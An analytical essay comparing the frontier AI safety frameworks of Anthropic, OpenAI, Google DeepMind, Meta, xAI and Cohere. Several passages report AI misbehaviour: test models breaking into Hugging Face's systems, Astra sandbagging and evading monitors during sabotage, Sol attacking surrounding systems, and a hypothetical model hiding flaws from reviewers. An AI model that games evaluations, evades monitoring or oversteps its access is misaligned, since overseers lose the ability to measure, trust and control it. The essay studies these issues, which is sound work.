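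In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for staying at the frontier. He considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. If the company ever came to think otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". Instead of a halt, he proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, he argues, a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its safety practices to avoid losing staff and customers. His evidence comes mostly from recruitment. When candidates tell a rival that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, the rival becomes interested in that practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

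This reply is hard to reconcile with the policy's treatment of marginal risk. If Anthropic has that much influence over its competitors, then the risks they pose are at least partly avoidable, and a pause by Anthropic might influence them too. If it has little influence, a pause would achieve less, but so would setting a good example. Amodei could answer that rivals will copy a practice that is cheap or attracts recruits, but not one that costs them a year's revenue. That is plausible, but he offers little evidence about how rivals respond to expensive practices.

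*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Appendix A did not clearly require this. A pause in general release also does not by itself limit how a company uses its models internally, and the policy locates the danger from automated research in that internal use. Still, Anthropic took this costly step without waiting for an agreement, and its competitors may or may not follow.

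## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a danger must meet before the company will routinely test its models for it. This rule is more exact than Anthropic's policy, which covers the risks that Anthropic prioritises most. Anyone can therefore check a harm that worries them against each of OpenAI's criteria and see which ones it fails to meet.

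This section is based on version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but had apparently not published it by early December.

### The criteria and the thresholds

OpenAI keeps a list of Tracked Categories, the capabilities it measures before each major release. A capability goes on the list if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
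2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in severe harm, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or in that actor's hands.
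5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many lesser harms through other policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, presents the criteria as a way to pick out the risks the company should prepare for in advance. Meta's framework partly inspired the criteria.

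OpenAI probably chose the last two criteria because it aims to prepare in advance, though it doesn't say so explicitly. A company can deal with a familiar, slow harm by learning from complaints and fixing the product, but it can't deal with an epidemic that way. OpenAI does note that experience with past releases helps in understanding existing risks, while a new risk may need strong safeguards before the harm has ever happened.

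Version 2 has three Tracked Categories, each with two capability thresholds.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without human intervention |
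| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

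A model that reaches High needs security controls during development and, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development as well. Version 2 doesn't specify what would be sufficient at Critical, so in all three categories it requires OpenAI to halt further development until OpenAI has specified this.

In every row, the risk comes from what the model can do. The harm can come from a malicious user or from a misaligned model acting on its own. OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users include refusals, monitoring and vetted access. Its safeguards against a misaligned model include human and AI oversight, restricted permissions and evidence that the model follows instructions. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomed the attention to misalignment, which the old version covered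 in a single sentence, but thought the proposed safeguards against it inadequate. It also objected that OpenAI generally doesn't say how confident it must be that a safeguard works, so the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently" reduce risk could mean almost anything.

In the row on self-improvement, OpenAI's Critical threshold for the pace of research is a fivefold speed-up that lasts for months. Anthropic's equivalent is a doubling, measured from a different baseline. A laboratory working steadily at four times its 2024 pace would not meet OpenAI's threshold. It would probably be at High, where the row lists only security controls as a safeguard, which implies that the main danger at this stage is someone stealing the model.

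The framework places five Research Categories below the Tracked Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these categories but has no thresholds for them.

### Four harms against five criteria

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the wording of the criteria, since OpenAI has not published a worked assessment of this kind.

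| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Mass political persuasion | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Yes | Arguably |
| Slow loss of skill or bargaining power | Yes | No | Possibly | Arguably | Doubtful |

AI help with making a pathogen easily meets the framework's criteria for a risk to track. The risk is measurable because experts have written tests for each stage of making a biological weapon, severe because thousands could die, and irremediable because nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. Even an old virus can count as a new risk, because the framework includes outcomes that are new for "that threat actor", and a novice could not have caused such an outcome in 2021.

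An autonomous cyberattack meets the criteria with a little more difficulty. Criminals were attacking hospitals long before language models existed, so only the scale and cost of the attacks would be new. The fifth criterion requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. A firm can restore its files from a backup, but a power cut affects people immediately. A quiet theft of secrets over several years would be harder to fit under this criterion. At the High threshold, OpenAI describes the risk as a greater volume of existing kinds of attack, so it is evidently willing, at least here, to add up many smaller harms.

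A political party could use a model to persuade voters through private, tailored conversations with ten million of them, and win an election it would otherwise have lost. This scenario is plausible, and it is new in the relevant sense because no party could have afforded that many canvassers. A laboratory can test how well a model argues, but the test results may not closely predict who wins elections. Opinions shift gradually, but the election result takes effect quickly and may stand for years.

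An election stolen through persuasion might not meet OpenAI's severity criterion, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If the new government started a war, thousands might die, but the persuasion would be several steps removed from those deaths. A definition that also counted the loss of self-government would include this case.

The fourth harm fails differently. Suppose that over fifteen years accountants hand so much work to AI that few can still check it, or that employers can replace staff so easily that nobody dares refuse a pay cut. If 100 million workers each lost $2,000 a year, the total would be $200 billion a year, about the size OpenAI has in mind. (Employers would gain some of what the workers lost, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a transfer of this kind is "economic damage".)

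Workers' loss of bargaining power could be a large enough harm to qualify. But testing a model would not reveal it, because it depends on how many firms adopt the model, what the law allows and whether workers have a union. The harm is also slow, so it would have to qualify as irremediable. Retraining and new labour laws look like feasible remedies, although workers who have lost bargaining power have lost one way to get such laws passed.

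OpenAI has some discretion in applying the criteria, as its treatment of AI self-improvement shows. Faster research doesn't injure anyone directly, but OpenAI tracks self-improvement because the risk is plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable", with consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI could have made a similar argument for persuasion, whose worst effects would also come several steps later.

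### Danger and what tests can reach

The second criterion selects for risks that can be tested for. The existence of a test doesn't make a harm any worse, so these may or may not be the most dangerous risks.

OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological capabilities in 2023 and moved them to the Research Categories in 2025. It gave two kinds of reason. The first was that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. The second was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This second reason is about the limits of testing, and would apply even if the danger were enormous.

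The criterion has a good defence, since a threshold can trigger safeguards only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI also continues to study some of the dangers it can't test for, as Research Categories. But these become Tracked Categories only once suitable tests exist, and the tests must measure a capability. Economists can measure falling wages or fading skills, but only by studying a population after people have adopted the technology. Harms of this kind might therefore never qualify, however good the data became.

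Sandbagging is also a problem because a model that can hide its abilities is harder to measure in every other category. OpenAI's framework calls for either finding a way to draw out the hidden ability or assuming a cautious upper limit for it. The second option replaces strict measurement with an assumption, which suggests that OpenAI could also make cautious assumptions about other things it can't measure well.

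### How persuasion left the framework

OpenAI (2023) included persuasion among the tracked risks in the first version of the framework, published on 18 December 2023. A model would have been rated Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion and released it.

Version 2 removed the persuasion category. OpenAI says the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion". It doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails, although the reference to severe harm suggests the third. It adds that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports technical standards and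 state laws for tracing where AI-generated content came from. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, also prohibits manipulating people's political views.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI. He also queried OpenAI's o3 model and got a recommendation to make persuasion at least a Research Category.

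OpenAI's explanation that persuasion doesn't meet the five criteria accounts for why it is no longer a Tracked Category, but not for why it isn't a Research Category. Research Categories are by definition capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". One of them, long-range autonomy, does cover some persuasion, since its definition includes tricking people into giving access when an attack requires it.

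The move also changed who has to act. While persuasion was a Tracked Category, a sufficiently persuasive model was a problem for OpenAI to solve before release, whatever its users intended. A ban on campaigning places the problem in users who break the rules, and content labelling leaves much of the work to platforms, legislators and readers. Neither deals with a model that influences people without any user intending it. OpenAI says it still studies its models' persuasive abilities and their effects on emotional well-being, but no result of that research would trigger a threshold in the framework. (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements, does have a section on harmful manipulation.)

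### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support the claim that they are.

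Under the framework's marginal-risk argument, if a rival released an unfiltered model that helped novices make biological weapons, OpenAI could probably drop the identity checks on a similar model of its own, as long as it kept its filters and monitoring.

OpenAI says it wants to avoid a race to the bottom, and the third condition does prevent the worst kind, because no developer following it could be less careful than the least careful developer. But every developer could come close to that level, and if the least careful developer has no safeguards, the condition is easy to meet.

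The clause is stricter than Anthropic's policy when a company doesn't know enough about its rivals. In that case, Anthropic no longer has a duty to delay, but OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place because it may relax them only after confirming what a rival has done.

However, under a less conspicuous passage, rivals' conduct can also affect routine decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments". The passage doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public how much this factor counted. The biological threshold is fixed relative to the tools of 2021, so the release of other dangerous models doesn't change it, but the level of safeguards a model needs after crossing it can fall as the risk from other companies' models rises.

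### What the framework requires

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines version 2 of the framework using the theory of affordances, which concerns what an object makes possible, and for whom. The paper uses a scale of whether a document refuses, discourages, allows, encourages, requests or demands an action.

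They first compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 types. OpenAI requests some evaluation of three types and some research on another three. It merely allows evaluation of the other 18, which include influence at scale, loss of human agency, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. The researchers then classified the wording that applies to OpenAI's chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

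An analysis of the framework concluded that it requests evaluation of a small minority of risks but does not demand evaluation of any, encourages the release of models with Medium capability for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if other developers have done so.

The last conclusion has the strongest support in the text. The chief executive or a designee appoints the advisory group's members, provides the resources for the work and makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. The group can only make recommendations, and the chief executive can decide without it. The board may reverse a decision but is not required to review one before a release. Coggins and colleagues portray the board's role as weaker still, saying that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads its safety committee. They cite the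 May 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, but Altman had left the committee by the end of that September.

The second conclusion is less convincing because it rests on OpenAI's removal of the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had no operational role. OpenAI had already released o1 with Medium ratings under the old version, so removing the labels probably changed little. The researchers are right that version 2 requires no extra safeguards below High, but whether that is reckless depends on how dangerous such models are, which their method can't show.

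The first conclusion follows partly from the researchers' definition of a demand as something nobody can get around. They stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. Counting types of risk also has a drawback, since environmental harm and mass-casualty weapons count equally. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI tests for many other things outside the framework, including hallucinations, bias and deception. They also acknowledge that their study was limited to one document and three actors within one company, and that they did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation or geopolitics.

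Even so, they make the useful point that a harm can be severe without being measurable, net new or instantaneous. OpenAI could reply that it uses these criteria to decide what to prepare for under this framework and never meant them to define severity. That reply is fair if another policy covers the remaining harms with comparable force. But for persuasion, the replacement measures have no capability threshold and no rule that could stop a release.

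### Astra and the Critical threshold

When OpenAI published version 2 of the framework, it had no model at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

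The evidence closely matched the wording of the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The five criteria handle this kind of danger well, since OpenAI had written down in advance what to look for and recognised it when it appeared.

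OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced an update in August but designated and released Astra under the old text. This didn't break a promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation, but the update was supposed to provide the rules that version 2 lacked for this situation.

The other passage is the instruction to halt development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. After models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI therefore slowed development a good deal, but did not halt all of it between saying that Astra might be Critical and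 confirming that it was.

Whether this complied with the instruction depends on what counts as specifying a standard. *Path to Astra* states that safeguards for Critical capability must robustly stop malicious users and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. That could count as a specification, but OpenAI published it after work had resumed, and it gives no measure of how robust or rapid the safeguards must be. OpenAI may have had a more exact standard internally.

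The same vagueness affects its conclusion that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to jailbreak it into giving cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. Other safeguards include automated classifiers, monitoring and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Without a stated standard, nobody outside the company can work out whether the combination is enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported OpenAI's admission that the restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work.

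The evidence on misalignment is also mixed. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra could do badly on evaluations undetected when testers told it to, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. They still matter for a framework that relies on measurement, because they show that a model can be capable of defeating the tests before anyone has seen it do so without being told to.

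Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each area reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Version 2 gives formal duties to the advisory group and the chief executive but none to a Preparedness team, so the document doesn't show whether the reported change mattered.

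### The rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and will revise the document to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment.

Version 2 concentrates on what a model could do after deployment, although it also covers important AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally. It requires full safeguards during development only at Critical. By August, however, OpenAI was treating training and testing as dangerous in themselves. It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, starting with models as capable as Sol, which it had rated only High. It estimated that monitoring would use roughly 20% as much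 computing power as running the monitored models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. Safeguards triggered by a measured capability give little protection when the company underestimates that capability.

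The rewrite was still unfinished in late September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing *any* frontier reinforcement learning run, and said OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which groups safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

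If the next version follows this pattern, it will impose more requirements before and during training, and depend less on first proving that a model has crossed a threshold. It may not cover more kinds of harm. The August announcement doesn't mention the five criteria, and stronger sandboxes would not prevent political persuasion or the slow loss of human skills.

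## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Cohere

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic and OpenAI, bases most of its rules on what a model can do. Meta instead starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent, and xAI pays special attention to how a model tends to behave. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, starts from harms that already happen when companies use them.

### Capabilities at Google DeepMind

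Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets each level by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to make one of them possible. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

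Before releasing a new frontier model, the company tests how close the model is to each critical level. It sets an alert threshold a little below each level so that a model doesn't pass the level unnoticed between rounds of tests. If a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal body has to accept the safety case before a general release.

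The levels fall into two groups. The first is misuse, in which a "threat actor" uses a released or stolen model for cyberattacks, manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second combines misalignment with AI research, because a model that speeds up research or has bad tendencies could weaken society's ability to manage AI.

This division determines where safeguards apply. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires them only when it releases a model outside the company, and it considers background checks and access controls enough for its own staff. For research and misalignment, it also requires them for risky internal uses, such as having a model build security infrastructure. In both groups, further development depends only on how well the company protects the model's weights, not on these safeguards. Google DeepMind may accept less protection than it recommends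 if other developers protect similar models no better.

### Models that get around oversight

One tracked level, Stealth and Situational Awareness, concerns a model's ability to use reasoning to evade oversight. A model reaches this level when it can discover and use details of its own situation, and get past basic monitoring, well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". For example, a model that writes code for Google might work out that reviewers read only some of its changes, then put a flaw in one they don't read.

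When a model has the relevant ability, Google DeepMind conducts periodic risk assessments and, if needed, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It may also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would lead to harm.

It is odd that this is only a tracked level. By the company's definition, a model that might significantly undermine human control therefore threatens significant but not severe harm, and it needs no safety case. Misalignment reaches the severe tier only once a model can automate AI research or substantially accelerate it. The company may be reasoning that a deceptive model with few other abilities can't do much damage, which is fair, but a deceptive model might be an excellent hacker and a mediocre researcher. The critical level for cyberattacks belongs to misuse, where the company assumes a human attacker.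 A model that broke into other systems on its own initiative, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, would therefore not fit well under either misuse or misalignment.

The categories have changed before. The framework's second version (Google DeepMind, 2025) divided the risks into misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Version 3.1 merged an exploratory misalignment category into the one for AI research.

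### Manipulation as misuse

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. AI News' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains* called this the most significant change in the update. A model reaches the capability level for this risk if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations during its conversations with them, and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company describes the level as exploratory.

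Classifying manipulation as misuse implies that someone deliberately uses a persuasive model against others. A government that deployed thousands of chatbots to talk opposition voters out of voting would fit this description. A companion app that gradually changed lonely users' politics while keeping them talking to make money from their attention would not, because it has no threat actor. Banning accounts and verifying users would help against the government's campaign, but addressing the app's influence would require the company to change its own product.

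OpenAI's framework requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, but Google DeepMind's does not. Google DeepMind keeps manipulation as a risk category, while conceding that its harm has a "lower velocity" and that society has defences against it. It uses these points only to argue against costly protection of the model's weights. The company doesn't name the defences, but if it means things like journalism and education, part of the work of countering manipulation falls to people who never agreed to do it.

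Google DeepMind takes rivals' conduct into account much as OpenAI does. It measures the extra harm from misuse against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected. It rightly doesn't list this factor for misalignment, since a rival's unreliable model doesn't make Google's own more reliable. It also warns that some safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, which is similar to the collective action problem Anthropic describes.

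Google DeepMind doesn't say who makes the final decision. It refers to "the appropriate governance function" and describes its governance in a single paragraph. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tracked levels but called the governance section thin and found little external accountability.

### Catastrophic outcomes at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, 7 April 2026) starts with outcomes Meta must try to prevent rather than with model abilities, reasoning that the outcomes change less. Meta then constructs threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome, identifies the abilities a model would need to contribute, and tests for those abilities.

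For example, one outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small cell learns enough to complete a complex laboratory procedure. The model abilities that would help include expertise in the relevant specialty and skill at explaining it to non-experts.

Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI uses the same criteria, plus a separate one for measurability, although Meta's definition of "plausible" requires a scenario that Meta can simulate. Meta says that some catastrophic harms will fail its criteria, for instance because they unfold gradually, and leaves those to its other safety processes.

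Starting from outcomes leads Meta to include large-scale fraud, which a list of alarming abilities might miss. One example is "pig butchering", in which a scammer spends weeks gaining a victim's trust before taking their savings. The ability to hold a friendly conversation doesn't look dangerous, and no single scam is a catastrophe, so the harm is visible only in the total losses.

Meta departs from its usual method for loss of control because it thinks many of the eventual harms are unforeseeable. It treats two failures as outcomes in themselves: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. Meta assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow. In one scenario, new abilities emerge faster than the organisation can test them. The developer's own pace is then part of the cause, and a better-behaved model would not fix that.

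Meta also describes a slower danger that it can't yet test for. People might rely on AI supervision for so long that their own skills fade, until nobody can effectively override a malfunctioning system. This resembles the gradual loss of skill that doesn't fit OpenAI's criteria well, but Meta is concerned about human oversight rather than workers' livelihoods. Meta lists the scenario for further research and sets no threshold for it.

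### What "uniquely" did

Meta based the thresholds in the first version of its framework, from February 2025, on whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. According to the critique *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, the company would stop development only if it couldn't mitigate the risk and the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe.

Suppose three developers release equally capable models, any of which could guide a novice through making a toxin. The first model released uniquely enables the attack, but the second doesn't, because the novice could already use the first. Once all three are available, none uniquely enables the attack, because withdrawing one would leave the novice two others. A test applied to one model at a time can therefore clear all three, even though withdrawing them all would stop the novice.

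The idea behind the word is reasonable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) holds that frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". As with marginal risk generally, this comparison becomes a problem when the existing tools are themselves AI models that become more dangerous every few months.

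In the current version, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main standard. A model meets the new standard if it is a material factor in the outcome, so the second and third models in the example could now count. Meta also changed its definition of frontier AI. The old definition covered only models more capable than the most advanced ones available, so the framework did not apply to a model that only matched them.

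Meta's method for measuring a model's contribution still includes a comparison with rivals. It defines an uplift study as one in which the control group may use textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If novices with Meta's new model did no better than novices with a rival's, the study would find no uplift, even if both groups far outperformed people without AI. But the "net new" criterion compares outcomes with what people could do without general-purpose AI. Meta doesn't explain which comparison would take precedence.

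The word "uniquely" also remains in one part of the critical threshold, which covers models that would uniquely enable a threat scenario and that Meta can't make safe to deploy as planned. Meta must reduce the risk from such a model before developing it further. If rivals' models already enable the same scenario, this part of the threshold doesn't apply. The model would still count as high-risk, so Meta couldn't deploy it without effective safeguards, but Meta could keep developing it unless development itself was dangerous.

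Meta relaxed other rules in the same revision. It changed the instruction at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". At the critical level, Meta promises to prevent theft of the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

### Open weights and sufficient safeguards

Meta has released the weights of some of its models for anyone to download. After a release, it can't monitor what people do with the model, ban users or recall it, and a user with some skill can train away the model's refusals. It therefore makes more sense to assess an open model by what its release would change in the world than by whether its filters work, because users may remove the filters within a week.

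When Meta tests a model for open release, it considers attackers who retrain the model. Meta itself trains the model on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable such attackers could make it. This is stricter than the testing for a closed model.

The word "uniquely" only partly suits open models. If an equally dangerous model is already on thousands of hard drives, nobody can withdraw it, and holding back another achieves little. But if the equally dangerous model is a rival's closed one, the rival can still block requests or shut it down. A company that released an open model because the closed one already existed would make a controllable danger permanent. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" but doesn't say which kind of rival model, open or closed, would make its own less than essential.

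Some of Meta's numerical tests are cautious. In cybersecurity, a model moves on to harder tests if it scores at least 75% in any category of simple hacking challenges, and it passes a challenge by succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model can therefore move on while failing most of its attempts. If every challenge were equally hard and a model solved each with probability *p* per attempt, its expected score would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%.

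Meta's example of adequate refusals is much less demanding. On questions that could help someone develop biological weapons, Meta would require safe responses at least 80% of the time, and 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of attack. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to three in five questions under attack. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier models. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with its requirement that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

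### Measured tendencies at xAI

The company that makes the Grok models wrote its current framework as xAI and now operates as SpaceXAI, the name used in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the framework, effective from 30 June, xAI (2026) sorts model behaviours into three groups. "Abuse potential" includes how easily a user can jailbreak the model, "concerning propensities" include a tendency to deceive, and "dual-use capabilities" include skill at hacking.

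Tendencies are worth testing separately because two models with the same abilities can use them differently. If both can disable a monitoring program but only one ever does so without being told to, a test of ability gives them the same score. Google DeepMind and Meta also consider tendencies, but mostly after a model has shown some worrying ability. xAI measures deception and sycophancy in their own right, as possible contributors to loss of control.

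Until this year, xAI also published a limit on dishonesty. In the previous version of its framework, dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. In an invented example, a tester asks whether a drug has side effects, and the model says it does. The tester then tells the model to act as the manufacturer's press officer and asks again. If the model now denies the side effects, that answer counts as a lie.

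A model that lied in 49 of 100 such cases would have passed. A tighter limit would have helped, but a model with a low average could still lie when it matters. For example, a model that lied only when asked whether it had tampered with its monitoring might lie in one test case out of a hundred, or in none if the benchmark didn't include that question. xAI warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

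xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also defines lying narrowly, as knowingly making a false statement that is meant to pass for true. A model that left out an important fact, or misled someone with true statements, would not be lying by this definition. xAI also trains its models by penalising bad behaviour, partly in situations designed to provoke it. If those situations resemble the benchmark, a better score might show that the model has learned to recognise such tests.

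One critic argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". This is a little too strong, since people who supervise a model need to be able to trust its answers. But the test puts pressure on a model to lie, so a model that fails may simply be too willing to go along with whoever is applying the pressure. Loss of control is more or less the opposite problem. (Meta gives a score of at least 40% on MASK as an example of an acceptable result, without saying how it calculates the score.)

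The June version names no benchmark and sets no numerical limit. It also drops the other published limit, under which models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI now says that it reviews "risk tiers" and adds safety margins, but the framework doesn't describe the tiers. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* still includes a test called MASK-Rectified, so the company apparently kept measuring dishonesty after it removed the limit. The old limit was weak, but outsiders could see that and check whether a model had met it.

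Two other changes affect what xAI represents as the problem. The December version gave "a rogue AI" as an example of a risk that grows with hacking skill, while the same sentence in the June version refers to "adversarial parties" using a model in a cyberattack. The June version also names manipulation as one of four main risks, in almost the same words as Google DeepMind. It describes how xAI will address the other three, but not manipulation.

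### Cohere's case for present harms

Cohere disagrees with the approach of setting thresholds for catastrophic abilities. The first version of its framework, which is apparently still current, concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" (Cohere, 2025). In its announcement, Cohere (2025) said more bluntly that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

Cohere first argues that many studies of dangerous abilities lack clear threat models or mature methods, though it accepts that long-term risks are important to consider. Research on biological weapons, for example, tends to look at whether a model supplies information and to ignore the other steps in an attack, such as getting materials and producing the agent. Cohere adds that these studies don't systematically compare a model with other sources of information, such as the internet. If Cohere is right, a capability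 threshold looks precise but relies on test scores that are only weakly linked to actual attacks.

Cohere also argues that risk depends on where people use a model. Its customers are businesses, which control who can use the model and what data it can reach. Cohere therefore rates each harm by its likelihood and severity in that setting. When a manager uses a model to summarise job applicants' résumés, Cohere rates discrimination as high in both likelihood and severity. It rates the severity of malware as high to very high but the likelihood as low, because companies restrict what employees may do with their tools. Cohere says the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

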